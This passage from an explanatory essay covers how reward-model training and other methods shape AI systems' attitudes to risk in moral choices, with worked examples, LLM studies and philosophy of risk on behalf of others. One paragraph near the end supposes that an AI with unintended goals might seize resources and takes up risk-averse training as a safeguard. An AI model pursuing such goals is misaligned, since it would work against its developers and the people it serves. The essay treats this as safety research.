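| 62.5% | 5.11 | 4.60 | neither | 90% |
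| 90% | 6.79 | 6.11 | gamble | 68% |
| 99% | 9.19 | 8.27 | gamble | 50% |

None of these people said anything about gambles. The share might be 60% instead of 90% because some respondents were tired or clicked the wrong picture, yet it determines whether the system gambles with 45 lives. The system is using agreement among raters as a measure of their attitude to risk.

The bottom row is probably the most realistic, since almost everyone would agree that saving 50 people is better than saving 45. It is also the most alarming, because the system would give up a sure rescue of 45 people for any better-than-even chance of saving all 50, even though a 51% chance saves fewer than 26 people on average. Asking people to compare saving 50 with saving none as well would not help. If 99% chose 50 there too, no set of rewards would fit all three comparisons exactly, but the best fit would still put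 the reward for saving 45 halfway between the rewards for saving none and saving 50.

Small changes in how many people agree can change the system's choice under risk. If 65% prefer saving 50 people to saving 45, and 99% prefer saving 45 to saving none, the system gambles. If 99.9% prefer saving 45 to saving none, a difference of nine people in every thousand, it chooses the sure rescue. If everyone agrees, no finite rewards fit best, and training keeps widening the gaps between rewards for as long as it runs. The system's attitude to risk then depends partly on when the developers stop training.

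### When the inference is valid

A theorem supports this procedure. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and see everything relevant, enough comparisons determine the best way to act, including when outcomes are uncertain. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the theorem, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates it.

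The theorem depends on people making mistakes. Someone who compares two lengths by eye is wrong more often when the lengths are close, so the error rate indicates how far apart they are. Similarly, if people pick the worse outcome more often when it is only slightly worse, their error rate contains the cardinal information that a ranking lacks. Skalse and colleagues point out that comparisons from a noisy judge are therefore more informative than those from a perfect one.

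They also warn that this depends heavily on the form of the noise. The Bradley–Terry formula is one way to turn a difference into a probability, and another common choice assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, if 99% prefer 45 to none, the captain's system would start to gamble when about 60.2% prefer 50 to 45, instead of 62.5% under Bradley–Terry. At 61%, the system would therefore gamble under the normal assumption but not under Bradley–Terry, even with identical data.

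A more basic problem is that people can disagree without any of them making an error. A 90% majority may consist of people who each lean only slightly one way, as Noothigattu and colleagues noted in their footnote on other researchers' work with kidney patients, or of people who are completely certain, with a minority equally certain of the opposite. Even if hesitation did measure how much better one outcome seems, it would be measuring strength of preference, which can differ from utility when someone dislikes gambling with lives, as the captain does. The theorem assumes that the quantity behind people's hesitation is the one whose average they want maximised.

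Without noise, the comparisons give only the order of the outcomes, which is not enough to choose between actions under risk. Knox and colleagues prove this with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risky action is better if the win is worth 11, and the safe one is better if it is worth 9, but noiseless comparisons of the outcomes would be the same in both cases.

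Knox and colleagues propose a different model, in which people judge how good a decision was and ignore how it turned out. Someone who judged this way would rank both outcomes of a good gamble above the safe outcome, so their rankings would show that the gamble was worth taking. In a delivery game, this model predicted people's preferences better than the standard one did. But that version of the game involved no chance, so the experiment does not show that people can ignore luck.

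Comparisons between gambles would avoid most of these difficulties. Skalse and colleagues show that if people maximise expected utility, their preferences between gambles determine the rewards up to the choice of zero and unit, apart from changes that don't affect any decision. This result requires no assumption about errors.

### From rewards to written answers

The calculation for the captain applies most directly to a system, such as a car's planner, that scores outcomes and then averages the scores, weighted by probability. It also applies when developers train an agent in a simulation where chance affects the results, and score each result with a reward model. Over many runs, actions with a higher average reward become more common, so the rewards can shape the agent's attitude to risk without the agent having to calculate anything.

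Chatbots are different, because their reward models score text. If someone asks a chatbot what the captain should do, the reward model scores the answer "take the sure rescue" as a piece of writing, without multiplying 6.79 by 0.9. It may give that answer a high score because raters liked cautious advice, or because the answer resembles good answers to other questions. A chatbot that reasons in text before answering may multiply the number of lives by the probability instead, which makes the two plans exactly equal. Its answer then depends on what it has learned from many kinds of text and training. The Bradley–Terry example is therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot will answer a question about a gamble.

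The formula still has an effect on chatbots, which is to exaggerate majorities. Developers normally limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, using a setting called β. If the model was equally likely to give either of two answers at the start, and training finds the best solution, the odds between the answers afterwards are the raters' odds to the power of 1/β. With β = 1, a 60–40 split among raters stays a 60–40 split. With β = 0.1, a typical value, odds of 1.5 to 1 become

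1.5^10 ≈ 58 to 1,

so the model gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time. The same would happen if raters had judged the gamble itself. Data on risk would replace an accidental attitude with the majority's attitude, and the minority's would nearly disappear.

### Objectives with a built-in attitude to risk

Some training methods take their objective from theories of risky choice. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), introduced in 2024, trains a model on individual answers marked as good or bad. Its objective borrows parts of prospect theory's value function. Each answer counts as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and further increases in a gain or loss matter less as it grows. Developers can also give bad answers extra weight, which resembles loss aversion. The objective does not include prospect theory's probability weighting.

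There is no reason to expect KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) to make a model gamble like a person, despite its name. The gains and losses in its objective are changes in how likely the model is to produce an answer, compared with the original model, not lives or money. If KTO were applied to dilemmas whose outcomes are certain, the training data would still contain no gambles.

Risk-sensitive training changes the treatment of chance directly. One common version maximises the average reward over the worst outcomes, say the worst quarter, instead of over all of them. For the captain, the gamble fails 10% of the time, so the worst quarter consists of 10 failures and 15 successes in every 100 attempts. Its score is

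(10 × 0 + 15 × *r*(50)) / 25 = 0.6 × *r*(50).

If 90% of people preferred 50 to 45, the gamble scores 4.08 under the more cautious objective, less than the sure rescue's 4.60, so the system reverses its earlier choice. But if 99% preferred 50 to 45, the gamble scores 5.51 and the system takes it, even though the developers asked for the same degree of caution. The attitude to risk that developers choose adds to the one already hidden in the rewards rather than replacing it.

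An agent's circumstances can also give it an attitude to risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to stop when they run out of resources. For example, an agent that earns money for its owner until its budget is gone has reason to refuse a fair bet that could end its run, because it would lose all its later earnings. An owner with a thousand such agents would hardly notice the loss of one. The paper shows that this kind of mismatch can lead an agent to take more or less risk than the person it works for would want, and proposes ways to reduce the mismatch.

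### Models' choices between gambles for money

Researchers have measured language models' attitudes to risk mainly with gambles over money. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) presented three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people, varying the wording, the order of the options and whether the amounts were gains or losses. It compared their answers with those of a hypothetical agent that always picks the higher expected payoff.

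The choices of the leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of the imaginary agent. Conversational models' choices correlated at below 0.5 and often changed when the options swapped places. People's choices correlated at only 0.14, but Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Neither group of models chose much like people. A second study, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), found a similar difference between models. In one of its conditions, a rule based on expected value predicted 82% of the choices of the small reasoning model GPT-5 nano, but 66% of those of the older GPT-4o mini.

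Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. All the leading models then moved away from expected payoff, with mostly moderate shifts in reasoning models and large ones in conversational models. People, by contrast, came closer to expected payoff when they saw a list. A designer therefore cannot use the description-experience gap found in humans to correct a model's choices. The same model may also treat an operation differently when it reads a hospital's records than when it reads "1% risk of death".

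Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to expected payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of that improvement, particularly in conversational models.

Ge and colleagues compared related versions of the same open models and traced the difference between the groups to training in mathematical reasoning. They found no systematic effect from direct preference optimisation, which fits the Bradley–Terry formula to pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. This suggests that preference training is not the main source of these models' attitudes to monetary risk. The study did not test the captain example, in which people compare the outcomes themselves.

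If reasoning models treat lives as they treat money, they will be indifferent between the captain's two plans. They would then have adopted moral risk neutrality because of their training in mathematics, without anyone having argued for it.

Fitted numbers from studies like this need careful interpretation because they can depend on the version of prospect theory used. With one version, Ge and colleagues estimated people's probability-weighting parameter, γ, at 0.79 for stated odds. A more standard version fitted the same answers about equally well but gave 0.13, which would mean an extreme distortion of probabilities. The contrast between the two groups of models appears under both versions.

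### Do models' preferences under certainty predict their choices under risk?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a counterpart of the human transfer question in language models. They asked 23 models to choose repeatedly between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They fitted utilities to the choices with a formula similar to Bradley–Terry, but with normally distributed noise. Then they added gambles to the comparisons and checked whether each gamble's utility equalled the average utility of its outcomes.

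The match improved as models became more capable, including for events without stated odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average over the individual candidates. So for larger models, preferences between certain outcomes are a reasonable guide to preferences between gambles. This is the most encouraging evidence for transfer in any kind of decision-maker. But the error is small only on average over many gambles, so models could still make mistakes in close decisions like the captain's.

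Mazeika and colleagues also found that a logarithmic curve often fits how models value quantities, including numbers of lives. Applied to gambles, such a curve implies great caution. An even chance of saving 10 or 1,000 people would be worth the same as saving 100 for sure, since

½ × ln 10 + ½ × ln 1,000 = ln 100,

although the gamble saves 505 people on average. But part of the curve's shape may come from how consistently a model tells two numbers apart. If it always prefers 20 lives to 10 but wavers between 1,010 and 1,000, the fitted utilities will flatten out even if it values every life equally.

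The same curves produce the study's best-known result, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Because the curves are logarithmic, this ratio only requires the gap in fitted utility between Japanese and American lives to equal the utility added by a tenfold increase in lives. The bias in the choices may be real, but the ten-to-one ratio depends on the fitted curve.

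A utility that predicts choices may have little influence on other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, including lives saved in different countries, and these utilities predicted about 94% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays and do other tasks, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who could not see the outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better work, since what they produced when simply told to try hard won 77% of comparisons. Predicting an agent's actions from its answers to dilemmas may therefore fail even before probabilities are considered.

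### How much the story matters

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models choices between a safe, a moderate and a very risky option, all with the same expected value. Each scenario came in two versions, one about gains and one about losses. In a championship game, the models chose the riskiest tactic in 86% of answers when their team was behind and in under 1% when the score was level. Prospect theory predicts this pattern. The pattern reversed in a story about changing careers, where the models chose the safe option in 87% of answers about losses and 42% of answers about gains. In a business merger, their choices differed little between the two versions.

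The championship result may reflect good sense as much as bias, because a team that is 15 points behind with two minutes left has little to lose. Still, the size and direction of the effect depended on the story. When Payne gave two of the models the same choices in purely mathematical form, the effect disappeared. Models that calculated expected values in their written reasons were not significantly less affected by the framing, so a correct written calculation doesn't guarantee that the model based its choice on it.

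Telling a model whose attitude to risk to imitate does not solve the problem either. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of people who had answered questions about gambles in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. Both models predicted more cautious answers than people had given, though o1-mini came closer. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the predictions were worse in Chinese than in English.

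Despite this sensitivity, a model may be consistently bolder or more cautious than others. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models and 100 people on three tasks: steering a drone in the wind, deciding how urgently patients need treatment, and investing money. Participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 before or after they acted, depending on the task. These ratings let the researchers distinguish participants who underestimated a danger from those who saw it and accepted it.

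Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the correlation between the drone ranking and either of the other rankings was only 0.33, which supports the qualifier "some" in the title. A hospital could not safely assume that a model cautious with investments will also be cautious with patients.

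The models' attitudes also covered a much narrower range than people's. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback averages away human differences, and the exaggeration of majorities would have a similar effect. But Sun and colleagues did not compare models before and after such training. Six models would probably cover a narrower range than 100 people even if both came from the same distribution.

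### Biases in moral choices

The money experiments don't show how models weigh one person's risk against another's. Studies of moral choices, most of them with guaranteed outcomes, have found biases that could also matter when outcomes are uncertain. According to *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that language models reproduce and amplify human cognitive biases in moral decisions. Preference training could cause this amplification by turning a modest majority preference into a near-certain answer, but other stages of training could also cause it.

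Models appear to be biased against causing direct harm. In *CORDA* (2026), ten models diverted the trolley to save five people in over 90% of runs. Yet models frequently ignored an explicit instruction to minimise total harm when following it meant actively harming someone. *CORDA* attributes this to safety training, in which outputs associated with harm receive low rewards. If that is right, a designer who inferred from the trolley answers that a model only counts deaths would be badly wrong about other cases. How the reluctance changes when the direct harm is only 1% likely is a separate question.

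Models also show a bias against leaving decisions to a fair chance. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) let models and people choose between two patients or flip a coin, and models chose the coin far less often. A patient with a slightly weaker claim would then lose a chance that many people would have given them. Rewards based on choices between two patients would make this bias worse, as in the case of Carla and Dan.

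Li and colleagues tested whether a model's answers to a written dilemma match its choices when it takes part in the story. They used scenes from a video game in which androids face conflicts between obeying humans, protecting them and surviving. Nine of the 12 models behaved significantly differently in the full scene, with pictures and dialogue, than in a text-only version of the same choice. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are no longer current, and a game about androids may invite role-play. Still, the study suggests that text dilemmas leave out more than probabilities.

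### The missing experiment

The most direct test would train a model on moral dilemmas with certain outcomes and then ask it to choose between gambles. No published study is known to have done this. The closest one concerns money. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, about 60 of each. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the good answer is a refusal. None of the examples were investment problems.

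The training changed the model's attitude to investments anyway. Asked about its attitude to risk, the copy trained on all three kinds of example called itself risk averse in 98% of its answers, whereas the original mostly called itself risk neutral. The trained copy also put less money into a gamble with an even chance of doubling or losing the stake. Instructions to love risk did not easily reverse the change.

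This shows that training on data without gambles can change how a model makes risky choices, but not why. The model may have learned to sound careful from a few dozen polite refusals, which is a different mechanism from agreement among raters. Training may also change a small model from 2023 more easily than a current one.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training two copies of a model on the same dilemmas about numbers of survivors, with all outcomes certain and the answers written in the same tone. In the training data, 60% of the answers would favour saving 50 people over 45 for one copy, and 90% for the other. If agreement among the answers shapes a language model's attitude to risk, as it does in the formula, the second copy should be more willing to give up a sure rescue of 45 people for a chance of saving all 50.

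## Whose attitude to risk a system should follow

Even if researchers knew exactly how people choose between gambles with lives at every probability, a designer would still have to decide whether a system should choose the same way. Some of those choices may be mistakes, and a system that acts for thousands of people can't match all their choices when they disagree.

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma sets out three views about which attitude to risk to apply when choosing for someone else. Say a patient can have a treatment that is certain to shorten their life by two years or one with a 10% chance of shortening it by 18. The second shortens life by only 1.8 years on average, but many patients would choose the first to avoid any chance of losing 18. Someone choosing for such a patient could defer to the patient's caution, apply any attitude to risk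 that a rational person might have, or apply one particular attitude that morality requires. Thoma calls these views deferential, permissive and required, and finds little agreement among philosophers about which is right.

### Correcting people towards expected value

Risk neutrality is the simplest attitude to require. The system would learn from people how good or bad each outcome is, estimate the probabilities itself, and choose the option with the best expected value. This makes sense if probability weighting is a mistake. Ann, from the hospital survey, refused the operation only because she gave its 1% risk of death too much weight. A system that combined her values with the true 1% would recommend the operation.

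Health economists often measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as a fraction of a year in good health. To find the fraction, they usually ask people about outcomes that are certain, for example how many years in good health would be as good as ten years with a particular illness. They then average the QALYs over the treatment's possible results, weighted by probability. Thoma points out that this imposes risk neutrality on patients, whatever their own attitudes to risk.

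Dilemmas with certain outcomes would then be useful again, provided that the answers show how much worse one outcome is than another. QALYs are meant to show this, since losing two is supposed to be twice as bad as losing one. The Moral Machine's answers don't, so a designer who took this view would still have to ask people new questions, but the questions could leave out probabilities.

Differences between formats are another reason for correction. In the study of medical gambles, people gave rare outcomes far more weight when they read the odds than when they learned them by sampling. A system cannot copy both sets of choices, and few people would defend the difference as a moral conviction.

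But caution is not always an error. The patient who gives up two years may understand what a 10% chance is and still not want to risk losing 18 years. Choice data alone cannot show whether such a patient has misjudged the probability or cares more about the worst case, because the same mathematics can describe both. John Quiggin interpreted the weights in his model as optimistic or pessimistic beliefs that differ from the known probabilities. Lara Buchak uses equivalent mathematics but thinks the weights can be rational.

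### Buchak's theory

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, describes a gamble as a guaranteed minimum plus a series of possible improvements. List the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and so on. The gamble's risk-weighted expected utility is

*u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …,

where *p*₂ is the chance of doing at least as well as the second-worst outcome, *p*₃ the chance of doing at least as well as the third-worst, and so on. The risk function *r* gives the weight a person puts on an improvement that happens only with that chance. It must be 0 for an impossible improvement and 1 for a certain one, and it must never fall as the chance rises. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the person is cautious, because an improvement with an even chance gets only a quarter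 of its full weight.

Now suppose a ship's captain has this cautious risk function and values every life equally. The worst outcome of the 90% gamble is that nobody survives, so the gamble is worth

0 + 0.9² × 50 = 0.81 × 50 = 40.5,

and the captain chooses to save 45 for sure.

The rescuer whose utility was the square root of the number saved made the same choice, and both would need about a 95% chance of success before they would gamble. Another gamble can tell them apart. Suppose a plan has an even chance of saving 40 or 50 people. The square-root rescuer considers this about as good as saving 44.9 people for sure, because the square root curve is almost straight between 40 and 50. For Buchak's captain it is worth only

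40 + 0.5² × 10 = 42.5.

If the alternative were to save 43 for sure, the square-root rescuer would gamble and Buchak's captain would not.

Buchak's theory can also accommodate the usual choices in Allais's lottery, which no utility function can do alone. With utility proportional to money and a milder risk function, *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.2, the sure $2,400 has a higher value than the gamble in the first version (2,400 against 2,398), and the $2,500 gamble has the higher value in the second (661 against 658).

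Buchak thinks that some consistent risk functions are unreasonable. Someone who always stays at home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, but places too much importance on the worst case. Buchak admits that nobody can draw a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable caution.

### Two problems with copying caution

Defenders of expected utility object that people with preferences like those in Allais's example cannot carry out all their plans. Suppose you learn, before you choose, whether your ticket is one of the 66 that pay the same under both options. If it is not, you face the same choice in both versions of the lottery: $2,400 for sure or a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. Someone who planned to take the sure sum in one version and gamble in the other must abandon one of the plans. People who maximise expected utility never have this problem.

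One possible reply is that people can stick to a plan because they made it. Thoma cites a paper in which Murray and Buchak compare risk attitudes to resolutions, which people can have reason to keep even when tempted not to. A designer could also build a system that keeps its plans. But Thoma doubts that one person's resolutions give anyone else a reason to act on them.

A different problem arises when the risk falls on other people. Suppose that all 50 people in the rescue are equally likely to be among those the captain saves, and that they care only about their own survival. Saving 45 for sure gives each of them a 90% chance, the same as the gamble. If the sure plan saves only 44, each person's chance falls to 88%, so all 50 would vote for the gamble, however cautious they are. Buchak's captain would still choose the sure plan, because 44 is more than 40.5, the captain's value for the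 gamble. A captain who multiplied the number saved by its probability would always agree with the passengers. The cautious captain can't justify overruling them as respect for their attitudes to risk, though there may be some other reason to do so, such as a duty to guard against losing everyone.

In her larger project, Buchak argues that a fair society would distribute goods as cautious people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone. *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* raises the related objection that her method recommends some choices that everyone affected would rationally oppose, and others that guarantee a worse distribution. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman 2025) rejects the assumption of equal chances. Both objections concern the step from one person's caution to a rule for everybody, which a designer also has to take. Neither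 shows that an individual is irrational to be cautious about their own life.

### When people's attitudes are unknown

Buchak's rule for taking risks on behalf of someone else is to use that person's attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise to use the most cautious attitude that a reasonable person could have.

Buchak's example is an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks you should apply ice, even if you would try heat on yourself, because no reasonable person could complain that ice was too risky. She thinks you would deserve criticism for applying heat, even if it worked and your acquaintance would have chosen it.

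Buchak contrasts this with buying someone ice cream. If you don't know whether they like chocolate or vanilla, it makes sense to be swayed by what most people prefer. But if most people would take a risk and a sizeable minority would not, she thinks the majority should not sway you.

If she is right, designers would need to know how cautious the most cautious reasonable people are, and they cannot use a survey to decide who counts as reasonable. They should not set a system's caution by averaging people's answers or by training a model to give the majority's answer.

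*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) objects that Buchak's rule considers the harm of exposing people to losses but ignores the harm of depriving them of gains. A bold investor has grounds for complaint if an overcautious adviser denies them a chance of a higher income. The paper argues that assuming losses matter more than missed gains is already risk averse. This objection seems strongest for money. It seems weaker in the shoulder case, because many people would find it worse to cause someone intense pain than to fail to relieve moderate pain.

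Caution can also be a poor default for people whose options are all bad. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for someone else even if it does not maximise expected utility, and that this is easier to justify when that person is vulnerable. As Thoma describes the argument, a gamble may be someone's only chance of a minimally decent life. Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, disputes using Buchak's rule for decisions that mainly affect future people, whose attitudes nobody can know.

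More recently, Buchak (2026) argues that making a risky choice for one person is closely connected to dividing benefits and burdens among several people. In an earlier version of this argument, the claims of a patient's worst-off possible future self come first. Thoma replies that this would seem to justify caution even for a patient who is known to be willing to take risks, which conflicts with Buchak's rule of deferring to known attitudes to risk.

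Whether a system should defer to a person's attitude to risk depends partly on what that attitude is. Suppose your financial adviser secretly bets your retirement savings on a long shot and wins. If your caution was only a strategy for getting money, you have everything you wanted. If you also object to the risk itself, the adviser has still done something you object to. Thoma thinks the usual arguments for respecting people's values extend to attitudes of the second kind, but doubts that they extend to attitudes that are only strategies. People may have both kinds, and it will be hard to tell from their choices which is which.

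### One choice or a hundred thousand

Another argument for maximising expected value is that it gives better results in the long run. Most people never face the same life-and-death choice often enough to benefit, but the designer of an automated system may. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines a rescue centre that can send its team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

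Suppose a designer must set one policy for 100 independent emergencies of this kind. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Refusing to gamble now seems unreasonably cautious.

The moral proxy problem is Thoma's name for the question of whom a system acts on behalf of. If the system stands in for the person who would otherwise decide, such as a driver or a rescue coordinator, it should sometimes be cautious. If it stands in for a designer or regulator, who controls many such decisions at once, it should be risk neutral in each. The coordinator can be cautious and the designer risk neutral without either being inconsistent, because the coordinator never has to decide 100 cases together. But the system can have only one policy, so somebody has to decide whose point of view it takes. The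 argument for statistical trolleys assumes the designer's.

When two options save similar numbers on average, a gamble may have to be repeated many times before it is very likely to save more people than the certain option. Thoma also considers a version in which the gamble has a 34% chance of saving three people. It still saves slightly more on average than saving one person for certain (1.02 people against one), but over 100 emergencies it has about a 46% chance of saving fewer. That chance falls to 1% only after roughly 27,000 emergencies.

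The argument also holds only if the outcomes are independent. In another of Thoma's cases, a self-driving car has a 0.3% chance of killing a person who is stumbling beside the road if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. Over 100,000 such encounters, always staying in lane kills 300 people on average and always changing lanes kills 200. But cars that run the same software share its errors. Suppose there is a 10% chance that changing lanes is three times as dangerous as the software estimates. Changing lanes then kills 240 people on average, still fewer than 300, but there is a 10% chance that it kills about 600. More encounters would not reduce that chance. The regulator faces one large gamble as well as many small ones, so it still needs an attitude to risk.

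Thoma thinks both points of view have drawbacks. If systems stand in for users, the users' caution will almost certainly lead to worse results overall. If systems stand in for designers, companies and governments will control decisions that individuals used to make, in matters where reasonable people disagree. A user may also have to live with the memory of a car taking a risk they would have refused. Sharing the responsibility does not remove the conflict, since it seems unfair to blame designers for the overall results of users' caution, or to blame users for gambles that make sense only across many cases.

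### Representatives and off-the-shelf tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues ask a similar question about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In their example, Nate and Kate agree on how good two restaurants are. Nate would take a 50% chance of a table at the better one, but Kate would rather book a table at the other.

A *proxy agent* represents its user and should take the risks that the user would take. This suits an assistant that sends emails or arranges meetings in the user's name. An *off-the-shelf tool* is a means of getting good results, and its developer sets or limits its attitude to risk. Users can still choose among tools with different attitudes to risk, as investors choose among portfolios, without answering questions about abstract gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a Charles Schwab table in which $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown to about $390,000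 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio, with a worst loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a worst loss of 44%.

A developer might compromise between these models by copying the user's attitude but ruling out extremes, starting with a default that adjusts partway towards the user, or making an agent more cautious with larger sums.

Current models do not reliably act as proxies. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. The models chose for themselves, for another AI, or for a human whose preferences they had to estimate. Most people are risk averse in experiments like this, but four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were almost exactly risk neutral whoever the tokens were for. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious when choosing for a human, accepting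 about one token less in place of the gamble than when choosing for itself.

Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models tend to be closer to risk neutral, apparently because they calculate expected values. But even GPT-5.6 Sol grew more cautious as the sums increased, and for gambles worth $10 million on average it would give up about 8% of the expected value to avoid the risk. An owner who tested it with small sums could misjudge how it would handle large ones.

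### Limits for the sake of everyone else

A car that copied a reckless driver's attitude to risk would follow that driver's preferences but endanger pedestrians, who have no say in how much risk it takes. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore argue that developers owe duties to society as well as to users, and may have to limit the risks that users can ask for. They also think developers should test agents with different attitudes to risk before release and publish the results, so that users can make an informed choice. Even with informed users, it might be irresponsible to offer an agent that would put a client's savings into lottery tickets.

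Some harms appear only when many agents act together. If many of them take more risks than most people do, they could drive up prices and force cautious people to take risks to keep up. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to fast traffic, where careful drivers have to speed because going much slower than everyone else is dangerous. They also warn that a few companies could come to make choices that millions of people used to make separately.

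The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill have proposed limiting AI systems' appetite for risk for safety reasons, separate from any aim of matching users' attitudes. If an AI system has goals its developers did not intend, it might try to seize resources. A risk-neutral system could find even a small chance of enormous gains attractive, and nobody could afford to pay it enough to cooperate. A sufficiently cautious one would accept a modest, reliable payment. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers could instil such caution by writing descriptions of a character that is cautious about its own resources and training four open models to behave accordingly. The models became substantially more risk averse, though the training worked better on some than on others.

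In the models where the effect was clearest, the caution carried over strongly from money to computing time, and more weakly to saving lives and to money for a user. Even weak carry-over could be a problem for users. An agent with exactly the caution that Dhoot and colleagues aimed for would take a sure $70 over an even chance of $10,000 or nothing. That may be reassuring when the money is the agent's own, but it would be very bad advice for most people's savings. Developers who want this protection would have to train a model to treat risks to its own resources differently from risks it takes for other people.

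## How to elicit values that hold under risk

A moral survey that adds probabilities to its dilemmas can still mislead. Someone who refuses to gamble with lives may care intensely about the people who could die, or may give a small chance too much weight, and we can't tell which from a single answer. Health economists have faced this problem for decades when calculating quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They value a year with an illness either by offering people a gamble or by asking about outcomes that are certain.

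### One illness, two values

Suppose researchers want to value life with constant back pain, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. In the standard gamble, they ask a patient to compare ten years of back pain with a treatment that either gives ten years in full health or kills the patient at once. They vary the treatment's chance of success until the patient has no preference. If that happens at 85%, and the patient maximises expected utility, the value of life with back pain is

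0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85.

In the time trade-off, a patient says how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with back pain. If the answer is seven, the value of a year with back pain is 7/10 = 0.70. The method involves no probabilities, but the calculation assumes that every year of life is worth the same.

Standard gambles usually give higher values. In *Health Utility Bias*, Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2010) pooled 27 studies in which people had also rated the same illnesses on a simple scale. Standard gamble values were 0.23 standard deviations higher than the ratings, while time trade-off values did not differ significantly from the ratings.

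*A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities* (Bleichrodt, 2002) attributes the difference to four influences.

| Influence | Value from the standard gamble | Value from the time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Later years are worth less than earlier ones | no effect | too low |
| Probability weighting | usually too high | no effect |
| Loss aversion | too high | too high |
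| Extra attention to the unit of the answer | either way | too high |

If the value of a lifespan grows with its square root, for example, seven healthy years are worth √7/√10 ≈ 0.84 of ten healthy years. The patient who answered "seven" then minds the pain much less than 0.70 suggests. Loss aversion instead raises the score, because it makes people reluctant to give up years they already have. The bottom row refers to people's tendency to focus on the unit they answer in, which is years in the time trade-off and probabilities in the standard gamble.

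The distortions of the time trade-off may roughly cancel. Bleichrodt cites several studies in which its values matched people's preferences about health better than those from the standard gamble, at least when researchers assumed that people maximise expected utility. Since asking about risk gave worse values than asking about certainty in these studies, replacing certain deaths with possible ones may not be enough to repair moral surveys. But the cancellation is partly luck, because it depends on how the question is asked. If researchers instead asked how many years of back pain would be as good as seven healthy years, loss aversion would make the value too low.

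### Correcting the answers

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed a way to correct utilities measured with gambles. Assume that the patient treats the sure outcome, ten years of back pain, as the reference point. The treatment then offers a gain (from pain to health) with probability *p* and a loss (from pain to death) with probability 1 − *p*. If *v* is the value of life with back pain, the patient has no preference when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

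*w*⁺(*p*) × (1 − *v*) = λ × *w*⁻(1 − *p*) × *v*.

The weights *w*⁺ and *w*⁻ are for gains and losses, and λ is how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size. Solving for *v* gives

*v* = *w*⁺(*p*) / (*w*⁺(*p*) + λ × *w*⁻(1 − *p*)).

With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for money, including a λ of 2.25, the patient's 85% becomes

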